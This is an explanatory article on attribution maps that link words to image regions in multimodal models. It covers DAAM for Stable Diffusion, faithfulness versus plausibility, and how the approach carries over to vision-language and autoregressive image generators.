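# Mapping words to image regions in multimodal models other than text-to-image diffusion models

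## What an attribution map shows, and the models it is wanted for

A text-associated attribution map is a heatmap over an image that scores how strongly each region is connected to a chosen word, phrase or answer. It is usually shown as a coloured overlay that is brighter where the score is higher. Researchers make these maps for neural networks that handle images and language together, such as models that generate an image from a written prompt, find the photograph that fits a caption, or answer a question about an X-ray. A radiologist reading a machine-written report could use a map that marks the part of the scan behind each finding, and a developer could use one when a model names an object that isn't in the picture.

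*What the DAAM* (2022) obtained a usable map from a text-to-image diffusion model's own attention, and such maps have been easy to produce for these models since. In other multimodal models, reading the attention the same way often gives noise or a clean-looking map that misleads. Part of the problem is that a "connection" between a word and an image region can mean several things.

### Location, routing and dependence

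A model is shown a photograph of a dog on a lawn and asked what colour the grass is, and it answers "green". A map for that answer might show where the grass is (location), which regions supplied information that reached the point where the model produced the word (routing), or which regions would change the answer if altered (dependence). A person can check location without running the model, but checking routing requires looking at the model's internals, and checking dependence requires an experiment.

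The three kinds of map can differ when a model answers from habit. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) uses the fact that grass is usually green as an example of prior knowledge from which a model can answer. Suppose a model answers that a lawn is green, and the lawn's patches feed heavily into that answer, but repainting the lawn brown doesn't change it. A location map and a routing map would both correctly mark the lawn, while a dependence map would be blank. Neither of the first two maps is therefore proof that the model got the colour from the picture.

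Models fall into this habit easily when they count. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) built 554 pairs of images that differ in one countable detail, such as a rabbit with the normal two ears and the same rabbit with four. It tested 16 vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text and generate text. Their mean accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 97.5% on the altered images. In 77% of their errors on the altered images, the models gave the usual count.

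Colour behaves differently, so the grass example needs a qualification. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave five VLMs pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. When asked what colour the object was in the picture, the models answered correctly at least 86% of the time. When asked what colour it usually is, they often still named the colour in the picture, and accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%. A current VLM would probably call a brown lawn brown. But neither the word "green" nor a well-placed highlight on the grass shows whether a particular answer came from the image.

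*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) tested how much six VLMs depend on the image region that a benchmark question is about. An object detector located the region, Zhang blurred it, and the models answered again. On 40% to 97% of samples, depending on the model and benchmark, the probabilities for the next word hardly changed. The blur did affect the output of the models' vision component. On a set of these insensitive samples, a simple classifier trained on that output distinguished blurred from sharp images with 72–79% accuracy, while the models' top word changed on only 2–11%. So an attribution map can mark the right region even when that region made little difference to the model's output. It is less certain that the models ignored the picture, because a blurred dog is still recognisably a dog, and the classifier shows only that the blur was detectable, not that it removed the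 evidence for the answer.

The regions a model attends to can also differ from the regions its answer depends on. In *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), the deeper layers of VLMs gave more attention to regions that people had marked as evidence than to the rest of the image, whether the answer was right or wrong. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the spatial pattern of attention barely predicted correctness. Yet masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in the VLM LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. The attended regions therefore matter on average, but a bright patch in an attention map does not show whether a particular answer depended on it.

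*AnswerMap* (2026) measured the gap on questions about text in photographs. Greying out the eighth of the image with the highest attention changed 19% of a VLM's correct answers, compared with 8% for a random eighth. The paper's method shows the model one strip of the image at a time, asks whether the thing in question is there, and builds a map from the answers. Greying out the eighth with the highest scores on this map changed 53% of the correct answers.

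The same paper distinguishes two kinds of dependence. A region is necessary if the model can't produce the answer without it, and sufficient if the model produces the answer from that region alone. In a photograph of two dogs, each dog is sufficient for the word "dog", but it may be that neither is necessary, because the other remains when one is removed. Removing one region at a time would then give both dogs scores near zero.

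*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and points out that either can hold without the other. A map over an image is plausible if it matches where people say the named thing is, and faithful if it matches what the output depends on. In a medical example from *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025), a model receives a chest X-ray and a clinical note and reports pneumonia. A heatmap on the hazy parts of the lungs and a highlight on the word "cough" both look right to a clinician, though the model may have used the word alone.

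*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness as a testable property of a map relative to a stated set of interventions. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for interventions of that kind.

### Tokens, attention and gradients

Most of these models are transformers or contain one, and a transformer works on a sequence of vectors called tokens. A text token stands for a word or part of a word. For images, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts a picture of $H$ by $W$ pixels into square patches with sides of $P$ pixels and turns each patch into a vector, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ image tokens. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches yields 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, so a map with one score per image token is coarse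 until it is smoothed.

Tokens exchange information through attention, in the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it. Learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The match between token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key gives a raw score $e_{ij}$, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

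$$e_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{m} \exp(e_{im})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. For token $i$, the operation returns the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its attention weight $A_{ij}$. If a query gives four patches raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. These four weights, placed over their patches in the image, form an attention map. The map shows how much weight each patch received for that token, but not what the patch's value contained or what later layers did with it.

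Each layer of a transformer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices, and a model stacks many layers. In *WISH*, Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) write $A^{\ell,h}_{i,j}$ for the weight from position $i$ to position $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. They count 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5, a much-studied VLM. A word therefore has 1,024 attention maps in that model, and producing a single map requires choosing which to keep and how to combine them.

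To produce a word, a text-generating model multiplies its last vector by an output matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model is autoregressive, meaning it adds one token to the text and repeats the process. A mask keeps each position from using information from later ones.

A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes as another changes slightly. For the logit $o(y)$ of a word $y$ and one attention weight, it is

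$$G^{\ell,h}_{i,j} = \frac{\partial\, o(y)}{\partial A^{\ell,h}_{i,j}}$$

When a patch has a large attention weight but a gradient near zero, small changes to the weight have little effect on that word's logit. Attention knockout tests a large change by setting $e_{ij}$ to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero, and measuring how far the logit falls.

### Where text and image meet

Text-to-image diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a prompt. In older ones, such as the first versions of Stable Diffusion, the prompt enters through cross-attention layers. *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) explains that the queries in these layers come from image positions and the keys and values come from the words. Each position splits its attention among the words, and one word's share at every position forms a grid in the shape of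 the image. The layer therefore computes a word-by-region table as part of its normal operation. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns against treating such maps as ground-truth masks of objects. Newer diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion 3, instead use joint attention, with text and image tokens in a single sequence.

Contrastive models, of which CLIP is the best known, have no such table because no layer links single words to single patches. One encoder turns the image into a vector and another does the same for the text. The image and text interact only at the end, when the model outputs the similarity of the two vectors.

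*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common VLM design with a vision encoder, a large language model and a small bridge module between them. In models such as LLaVA, the image tokens and the question form one sequence, and the language model attends to both together. The query comes from the position that is about to produce a word, and the keys come from the image, the question and the answer so far. The attention weights on the image therefore sum to less than 1, and a word late in a sentence may depend more on the words before it than on the image.

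Autoregressive image generators use the same next-token procedure to produce images. The model takes the prompt and generates image tokens one at a time, then a decoder converts them into pixels. Each image token can depend on both the prompt and the earlier image tokens, so a word may influence a region indirectly, through a neighbouring region.

The direction of cause and effect differs between these model families. In a generator, whether diffusion or autoregressive, words in the prompt influence regions of the picture, so the natural experiment is to change "dog" in the prompt and see which part of the picture changes. In a VLM, regions of the picture influence the words in the answer, so the experimenter changes the picture and observes the answer. A contrastive model computes a single score from the picture and the text, and a map shows how much each region contributes to the match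 with that text. A formula taken from one family may still run in another but measure something different.

### Scoring a map with four patches

The usual score for plausibility is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by the total area they cover. Since a heatmap has graded scores, someone first has to choose the cut-off above which a patch counts as marked. For example, the photograph of the dog can be cut into four patches: the dog's head (1), the hand with the lead (2), the dog's body (3) and bare lawn (4). A person who outlines the dog marks patches 1 and 3. If the two highest-scoring patches in each map count as marked, map A, which scores 1 and 3 highest, has an IoU of 2/2, or 1. Map B scores 1 and 2 highest, so it shares one patch with the outline out of the three they cover together, and its IoU is 1/3. The mean IoU over many images or categories is called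 the mIoU.

*RISE* (2018) objected that regions drawn by people cannot show what caused a model's decision, and proposed the deletion and insertion tests instead. Deletion removes regions in the order the map ranks them, and insertion starts from an empty image and restores them in the same order. Both track the probability of the answer. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) explains that a smaller area under the probability curve is better for deletion and a larger area is better for insertion. Deletion is closer to a test of whether regions are necessary for the answer, because it starts with the whole image, and insertion is closer to a test of whether they are sufficient.

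Suppose the model recognises dogs partly by their leads. With invented probabilities for the word "dog", the two maps score as follows.

| Test and order of patches | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A (1, 3, 2, 4) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.375 |
| Deletion, map B (1, 2, 3, 4) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
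| Insertion, map A (1, 3, 2, 4) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.575 |
| Insertion, map B (1, 2, 3, 4) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.650 |

The model relies more on the lead than on the dog's body, and map B ranks them in that order. Map B therefore scores much lower than map A on IoU but higher on both of the other tests. A developer would want map B because it exposes the shortcut, while map A would be better for cutting the dog out of the photograph.

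Whether a higher deletion score is better depends on how a paper defines it. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) measures plausibility with IoU and faithfulness with deletion and insertion. It reports the drop in log-probability after deleting the top 10%, 20% and 30% of pixels, so a higher deletion score is better there. The tests also have weaknesses, including the need to choose what replaces a deleted patch.

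### What the 2025 survey listed as unexplored

The survey by Lin and colleagues covered contrastive models, VLMs and text-to-image diffusion models, and identified several gaps in the research. It described cross-attention as well studied in the older diffusion models but still an open area in diffusion transformers and VLMs. Heatmaps had worked for image classification and short question answering, but their use with long texts about an image remained underexplored. The survey left out models that both understand and generate images because there were no mechanistic studies of them. It also found no shared benchmark for interpretability methods on multimodal models, which makes it hard to compare maps from different papers. The later sections cover work on these gaps since the survey.

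## How the map is read from a text-to-image diffusion model

*What the DAAM* combined Stable Diffusion's cross-attention weights into one heatmap per word, a method called diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM). The researchers chose attention because the usual alternatives were impractical. A gradient-based map would need a backward pass through the network for every pixel at every denoising step. Changing the input and comparing the results also worked poorly, because even minor changes produced a significantly different picture in pilot experiments.

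### From attention weights to a heatmap

The model in the paper is Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder. The text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. The denoising network, a U-Net, works on a small grid for 30 steps in these experiments. In each step, it shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it. Cross-attention layers sit at several of these stages, so their attention maps come in several sizes. The decoder turns the finished grid into a 512-by-512-pixel image.

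DAAM takes five steps:

1. During generation, store the cross-attention weights from every layer, head and denoising step. Each head gives one grid of weights per word.
2. Enlarge every grid to the size of the image with bicubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves between the known values.
3. Add up all the enlarged grids that belong to the same word.
4. Divide the result by its largest value, so that the highest score is 1.
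5. If a yes-or-no mask is needed, keep the pixels that score at least some threshold $\tau$.

Let $\tilde{A}^{t,\ell,h}_k[x,y]$ be the enlarged grid for word $k$ from step $t$, layer $\ell$ and head $h$. The heatmap $D_k$ and the mask $B_k$ are then

$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{t,\ell,h} \tilde{A}^{t,\ell,h}_k[x,y], \qquad B_k[x,y] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_k[x,y] \ge \tau \cdot \max_{x',y'} D_k[x',y'] \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

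Adding the grids and averaging them give the same mask, because the threshold is relative to the map's own maximum. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes DAAM as an average over heads and steps, and counts 128 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion 1. With 30 steps, that makes 3,840 grids for each word.

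The normalisation gives every word's map a maximum of 1, even if the word received little weight anywhere. In *What the DAAM*, a comma has a visible heatmap although its weights were weak. Brightness can therefore be compared within one word's map, but not between the maps of different words.

### A worked example

Suppose the prompt consists of the words "dog", "lead" and "lawn", and the locations are the four patches of the earlier dog photograph. In one attention head, location 1 gets raw scores of 2, 0 and 0. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, its weight on "dog" is $7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1) \approx 0.79$, and its weights on the other two words are about 0.11 each. With invented scores for the remaining locations, the head produces this table:

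| Location | Raw scores (dog, lead, lawn) | Weight on "dog" | Weight on "lead" | Weight on "lawn" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, dog's head | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2, hand with lead | 1, 2, 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 3, dog's body | 2, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 4, bare lawn | 0, 0, 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

The softmax is applied along each row, and the map for a word is a column. For "dog", the column is 0.79, 0.24, 0.67 and 0.11. With $\tau = 0.4$, the cut-off is $0.4 \times 0.79 \approx 0.32$, so the mask contains locations 1 and 3. The mask matches the outline of the dog exactly, so the IoU is 1.

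If we add a second head that weights all the words equally, with raw scores of 0 and weights of 1/3, the sums for "dog" become 1.12, 0.58, 1.00 and 0.44, and the cut-off rises to 0.45. Location 2 is now in the mask, and the IoU falls to 2/3. This happens because the second head adds the same amount everywhere, which raises the background relative to the maximum. A real DAAM map includes heads of both kinds.

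### Why the reading is easy here

Each query in these layers corresponds to a position in one of the U-Net's intermediate grids. Because the U-Net is convolutional, that position corresponds to a square area around the same place in the final image, so resizing the grid is enough to overlay the attention weights on the image.

The softmax at each image location also divides attention among only the prompt's tokens, though padding and other special tokens take a share in practice. Image and text tokens share the attention weight in a VLM, and also in diffusion transformers with joint attention.

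The result of the attention goes back into the location whose query produced it. In the example, location 1 receives the weighted values $0.79\,v_{\text{dog}} + 0.11\,v_{\text{lead}} + 0.11\,v_{\text{lawn}}$, and that part of the picture develops from the mixture. Each weight therefore describes how much of a word's value goes to a location. Other layers of the U-Net then pass information between locations, which the map doesn't record.

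Finally, the model repeats the computation many times, and averaging smooths out much of the noise. In an appendix, *What the DAAM* tested whether all the repetitions are needed by summing over only the first or last few denoising steps, and over only some of the layer resolutions. The results suggest that every step and layer helps the map match the objects.

The maps differ from step to step. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* recorded DAAM maps separately at each of 30 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, for 60 prompts with 16 random seeds each. A word's attention was broad at first and shifted a lot between steps, then settled. By the last step for "a red apple on a wooden table", the map for "apple" was concentrated on the fruit, while the map for "table" spread over the surface beneath it.

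Averaged maps also vary with whether the model draws the concept. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) inserted a concept into the prompt at different points during generation in SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model. The concept's averaged map tended to be focused at insertion points where the concept usually appeared in the image, and weak or diffuse at points where it usually didn't. The paper compared these maps only by eye.

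In a test by Park and colleagues, selecting heads brought only a small gain, which depended on picking the right number. They generated 100 pictures of single animals with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and outlined the animals with a segmentation model, Grounded-SAM. They ranked heads by how often each one responded most strongly to words for animals. At a threshold of 0.4, all 128 heads together scored 0.754 mIoU, the 30 most relevant heads scored 0.777 and the 30 least relevant scored 0.617. But the top 20 scored 0.700 and the top 40 scored 0.741, both worse than using every head. The researchers picked the number of heads on the same benchmark.

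Selecting heads was more useful for an ambiguous word. Given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. The full average for "mouse" marked both. The heads most relevant to animals marked only the rodent, and those most relevant to electronics marked only the computer mouse.

### Changing the weights changes the picture

DAAM only reads the attention weights. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) had already edited them in Google's diffusion model Imagen, in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*. They generated an image from one prompt and stored its attention weights. They then generated a second image from an altered prompt with the same random seed, replacing its weights with the stored ones. The value vectors still came from the new prompt, so the stored weights determined where in the image the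 new words took effect.

With the stored weights, changing "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" kept the layout and turned lemons in the background into pumpkins. Without them, the same seed and the new prompt gave a cake of a completely different shape. The researchers could also transfer the weights of a single word, such as "butterfly", which kept the butterfly as it was while the rest of the scene changed.

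In another experiment, they multiplied one word's weights by a factor between −2 and 2. For "a fluffy red ball", this made the ball more or less fluffy.

These edits are experiments on the model, so they are stronger evidence than a heatmap that looks right. They show that the weights help determine the layout and how strongly a word appears. The weights can even override the prompt. When the researchers changed "bicycle" to "car" but kept the old weights through every denoising step, the model drew a bicycle again. When they kept the old weights only for the early steps, where the composition forms, the model could draw a car.

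However, Hertz and colleagues could not use the method to move an existing object to another part of the picture. The maps are also coarse. Imagen composes a picture at 64 by 64 pixels, and its finest attention grid that includes text is 32 by 32. In the Imagen layers that put text and image keys into the same softmax, the researchers edited only the weights on the text.

### How well the maps match the picture

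*What the DAAM* measures the plausibility of DAAM masks by comparing them with hand-drawn outlines of every countable noun that appears in two sets of 500 generated pictures. One set used real captions from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the other used the same captions with the nouns swapped at random to make unlikely scenes.

The table gives the mIoU in percent. "80 classes" covers only the kinds of object labelled in COCO. Mask2Former learned to segment those classes from labelled examples. CLIPSeg also trained on labelled outlines but accepts any phrase, and STEGO trained without labels.

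| Method | Real captions, 80 classes | Real captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the whole image | 21.7 | 20.6 | 24.8 | 24.0 |
| STEGO | 42.0 | 61.3 | 38.2 | 56.6 |
| DAAM, $\tau = 0.4$ | 62.8 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| CLIPSeg | 74.2 | 67.0 | 79.0 | 64.5 |
| Mask2Former | 82.0 | 27.4 | 85.0 | 25.9 |

DAAM's scores of 58.8 to 64.8 are good for a method not trained for segmentation, though it has an advantage over STEGO because it is given the words to look for. Moving the threshold to 0.3 or 0.5 lowered the scores by at most about five points, and 0.3 was slightly better in one of the four columns.

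DAAM scored much lower on photographs. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, applied it to real COCO images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and got about 35% mIoU. Marking the whole image scored 15%, so the objects filled less of the frame than in the generated sets, which makes them harder to outline with a coarse map. The two results are not directly comparable for that reason, but the scores on generated images clearly don't carry over to every captioned image.

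Outlines don't work for words such as "running" because nobody can say exactly which pixels show it, so the DAAM researchers showed people the picture, the prompt and the heatmap, and asked how well the highlighting reflected the word. They sampled 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech and collected three ratings per word, on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent". After they removed words that any rater found too abstract, six parts of speech had enough ratings left.

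Average scores ranged from 3.4 to 4.2, where 3 is "fair" and 4 is "good". Nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good" or slightly above, while numerals and adverbs scored closer to "fair". The raters judged whether a finished map made sense, which is an easier test to pass than matching an outline drawn in advance. The paper concedes that a map for "quickly" could equally well explain "running". Captions also tend to describe concrete things, so the results don't cover words like "love" or "dignity".

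### Words whose maps overlap

The same paper compared the maps of grammatically related words in 1,000 captions. As a baseline, maps for unrelated pairs of words had a mean IoU of 47.5%, so two words in the same prompt often share much of the picture. The mean was 66.6% for pairs that refer to the same thing.

The overlap is often lopsided. On average, a verb's map covered 76% of its object's map, while the object's map covered only 46% of the verb's. This makes sense for an action, which involves the object and its surroundings. It is more surprising that an adjective's map also extended well beyond the thing the adjective described. It covered 78% of the noun's map, while the noun's map covered only 62% of the adjective's.

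The researchers tested whether this affected the image by generating "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and then replacing "rusty" with "metallic" and "wooden", keeping the attention weights fixed as Hertz and colleagues had done. The shed changed along with the shovel, turning grey for "metallic" and wooden for "wooden". The broad map for "rusty" would score badly against an outline of the shovel, but it showed fairly accurately where the adjective affected the image.

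Similar nouns also interfere with each other. The researchers generated 1,000 pictures from prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra" and asked people which objects were present. Both objects appeared in 52% of the pictures when the nouns belonged to the same category, such as wild animals, and in 61% when they didn't. The overlap between the two nouns' maps, measured by IoU, predicted failure much better than category did. Both objects appeared in 72% to 78% of the pictures when the IoU was 0.4 or less. When it was 0.6 or more, both appeared in only 36% of the pictures for dissimilar nouns and 10% for similar ones.

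*Text Embedding is Not All You Need* (Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu, 2024) describes the same pattern with the prompt "a black car and a white clock". The map for "car" should overlap with the map for "black" but not with the map for "clock". When maps overlap wrongly, the picture tends to have flaws such as a missing object. Checking for wrong overlaps may be the most practical use of the maps for a developer, since it needs no outlines and works on the model's own output.

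### What a word's map leaves out

Each map is labeled with one word, but the vector used to compute it may contain more or less than that word, because the text encoder lets tokens exchange information before they reach the U-Net. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Follow the Flow*. They encoded a whole prompt, replaced every vector outside one word or phrase with padding, and generated a picture from the result. They then used a VLM to check what the picture showed.

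The vectors for "pool" in the prompt "a pool by a table" produced an image of a pool table when used on their own. A heatmap for "pool" would mark that table without showing that "table" had changed the meaning of "pool". In the model FLUX-schnell, one item carried visible information from another in only 11% of 15,950 pairs. For example, the vector for "dog" in "a green dog" carried no visual trace of green. The rate may differ in Stable Diffusion, because its CLIP encoder passes information only from earlier words to later ones, while FLUX's main text encoder passes it in both directions.

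The opposite problem arises when one word consists of several tokens. The encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector for "lic" produced a pelican by itself. Among words and phrases with at least two tokens, 52% of the tokens failed this test in cases where another token passed. Making a map for "pelican" therefore means choosing one of three grids or combining them, and two belong to tokens that contribute almost nothing to the bird. Kaplan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise such redundant tokens from their vectors with 83% accuracy.

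Attention weights also show which regions receive information from a word, but the picture may not depend on that information. Kong and colleagues tested this by turning a photograph back into noise and regenerating it from a caption with one word missing. Leaving "bed" out of a caption about a woman in a hospital changed nothing, because the rest of the caption already implied a bed. The attention map can highlight an object even when the word for it is redundant.

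They proposed a different map that measures what a word adds to the rest of the prompt. The denoising network predicts the noise in a noisy image twice, once with the full prompt and once without the word, and the map shows where the two predictions differ:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{2} \int \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat{\epsilon}_\alpha(x_\alpha \mid c) - \hat{\epsilon}_\alpha(x_\alpha \mid y, c)\right)_j^2\right] d\alpha$$

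Here $x_\alpha$ is the image with noise at level $\alpha$, $\hat{\epsilon}_\alpha$ is the predicted noise, $y$ is the word, $c$ is the rest of the prompt and $j$ is a pixel. If the two predictions agree at a pixel, the word's score there is zero. The score estimates conditional mutual information, which is the information the word gives about the pixel once the rest of the prompt is known.

This measure was much better than attention at predicting how much a picture would change after an edit. When the change was local, the two were about equally good at predicting which pixels would change, and both did poorly when a small edit altered the whole picture. On segmentation, the new map scored 34% and DAAM scored 35%. The new map tended to pick out details such as an elephant's eyes and tusks. It left "airplane" almost blank when the caption also contained "turboprop", because the second word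 made the first redundant.

Segmentation would count both of these as errors, although they may accurately show what the word contributes. It would also penalise a map that locates an aeroplane partly by its vapour trail. DAAM's mIoU therefore shows that the weights fall on the named objects, but not whether those objects would disappear without the word. The DAAM paper cites earlier work on language models in which gradients often predicted the effect of an attention weight better than its size did.

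In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) test causal faithfulness in Stable Diffusion by removing words from the prompt. They record the cross-attention during generation and turn it into a map for each token. Then they remove one word and generate again with the same random seed. For each head, they compare how the contributions are distributed over the tokens before and after the removal. The difference gives a "spike score", which identifies the heads and modules that change most when the word is removed. On prompts with several objects or relations, they find systematic differences between heads and across denoising steps.

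Fixing the seed removes one source of variation, but taking out a word also changes the encoder's vectors for the words after it, so a head's attention may change because of the altered context as well as the missing word. The spike score measures only the change in attention, so a head can score highly while the picture stays almost the same, as it might for the redundant "bed". A test of the heatmap therefore also has to compare the region it marks with the pixels that change.

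## Whether diffusion or the attention layout makes the map easy

Early Stable Diffusion models differ from a VLM such as LLaVA in at least two ways that could explain why DAAM works. They generate by removing noise, and they have separate cross-attention layers in which image positions query the words. Other models have only one of these features, so their maps help show which one matters.

### An image generator without diffusion

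LlamaGen is an autoregressive image generator. Its sequence starts with the prompt's tokens, and the image tokens follow row by row. A 512-by-512-pixel image takes 1,024 tokens, in a 32-by-32 grid. Each image position attends to the whole prompt and to the image tokens before it, with one softmax over both.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Anchor Token Matching*, found that this attention had little spatial structure in its weights from image positions to words, which correspond to a DAAM map. The weights among the image tokens did show the layout of the picture, because positions in similar parts of the scene had similar attention patterns. Both findings rest on example pictures, without an overlap score.

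Distance explains part of the problem. A LlamaGen token attends most to the tokens just before it, and its attention peaks again every 32 tokens, at earlier tokens in the same column. Hu and colleagues attribute a further pattern to this preference for nearby tokens: the earliest image tokens, which come right after the prompt, attend to the text more than later ones do. A heatmap for "dog" would therefore tend to be brightest at the top of the picture, wherever the dog is. *Understand Before You Generate* (2025) found the same preference for nearby tokens in a LlamaGen model that works from a class label, and *Make It Efficient* (2025) also reports the regular peaks, but neither result concerns maps for words.

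A word can still affect a region whose tokens put little direct attention on it. Suppose a token in the dog's body puts 0.05 of its weight on "dog" and 0.6 on a token in the dog's head, which put 0.5 on "dog" in an earlier layer. The path through the head has a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, six times the direct weight, but the map for "dog" shows only 0.05 at the body.

Hu and colleagues also disturbed image tokens at different points in the sequence and measured structural similarity, a score that compares local patterns in two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical. Disturbing the first 20% of the tokens changed the score by 0.56, while disturbing the last 20% changed it by only 0.08 and mostly affected fine textures and edges.

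A causal order would produce this difference. The first 20% of tokens cover roughly the top six rows, and all of the roughly 820 later tokens can attend to them, so a disturbance there can alter everything below. The last 20% can affect only one another. Because they cover a fifth of the picture, they can move a score averaged over the whole image only so far, so area accounts for some of the gap. The test shows that influence passes between image tokens, but it doesn't measure how much of a word's influence spreads this way.

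Copying attention weights, as Hertz and colleagues did in Imagen, also worked badly in LlamaGen. On a measure of how far an edit shifts the layout, where lower is better, changing the prompt alone scored 113.95 and copying the weights as well scored 103.94. Hu and colleagues' method, which samples many candidates for each image token and keeps the one closest to the original, scored 31.79. In the same comparison, Hertz and colleagues' method, Prompt-to-Prompt, scored 88.46 with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which makes the contrast with diffusion less clear. In that test, however, it first had to turn a given picture back into noise.

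### Autoregressive models that work scale by scale

Later work on a different kind of autoregressive generator found the opposite pattern. These models predict a coarse grid of tokens first and then add finer grids. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) writes the picture's representation at scale $s$ as

$$f_s = \sum_{i=1}^{s} \text{upsample}(\text{lookup}(r_i))$$

Here $r_i$ is the grid of tokens at scale $i$, "lookup" turns each token into a vector, and "upsample" enlarges the grid to the current size. The model predicts all the tokens of one scale in parallel, so it doesn't generate the top of the picture before the bottom.

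*Rethinking Structure Preservation in Text-Guided Image Editing with Visual Autoregressive Models* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) visualised the attention in a scale-by-scale model with separate cross-attention layers. The cross-attention roughly located the objects, much as in diffusion models, so a model can have a rough word map without diffusion. The attention among image tokens lacked the spatial pattern that diffusion models show. This is the reverse of the pattern in LlamaGen. The evidence is again visual, and the model differs from LlamaGen in both attention layout and generation order, so the comparison can't show which difference accounts for the map. Infinity-2B, another scale-by-scale model, concentrates much of its attention on the first token, according to *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026), so its raw attention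 weights still need careful interpretation.

For editing, Xia and colleagues locate the affected region without attention. They take the original picture's tokens $R_k$ at scale $k$ and compare their probabilities under the original and the new prompt:

$$M_k = \left[\,P_k^{\text{src}}(R_k) - P_k^{\text{tgt}}(R_k) > \tau\,\right]$$

The mask $M_k$ marks tokens whose probability falls by more than the threshold $\tau$. Like the map by Kong and colleagues, it measures how a change of wording affects each location. Guidance exaggerates the prompt's effect on the output, so higher guidance enlarges the differences and a fixed threshold marks more of the background. Xia and colleagues therefore apply two thresholds and keep only what passes both.

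### Cutting a word map out of joint attention

Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux are diffusion models with joint attention, so their table of raw scores has four blocks:

$$\begin{bmatrix} q_I \\ q_T \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} k_I^\top & k_T^\top \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} q_I k_I^\top & q_I k_T^\top \\ q_T k_I^\top & q_T k_T^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

The subscript $I$ stands for image and $T$ for text. Image positions query words in the top-right block, as in the older cross-attention layers, and words query image positions in the bottom-left block. Papers name the blocks inconsistently. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) calls the top-right block "text-to-image", while *Seg4Diff* (2025) calls it "image-to-text".

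The medium version of Stable Diffusion 3 has 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens. One word's column in the top-right block therefore has 4,096 entries, which form a 64 by 64 map.

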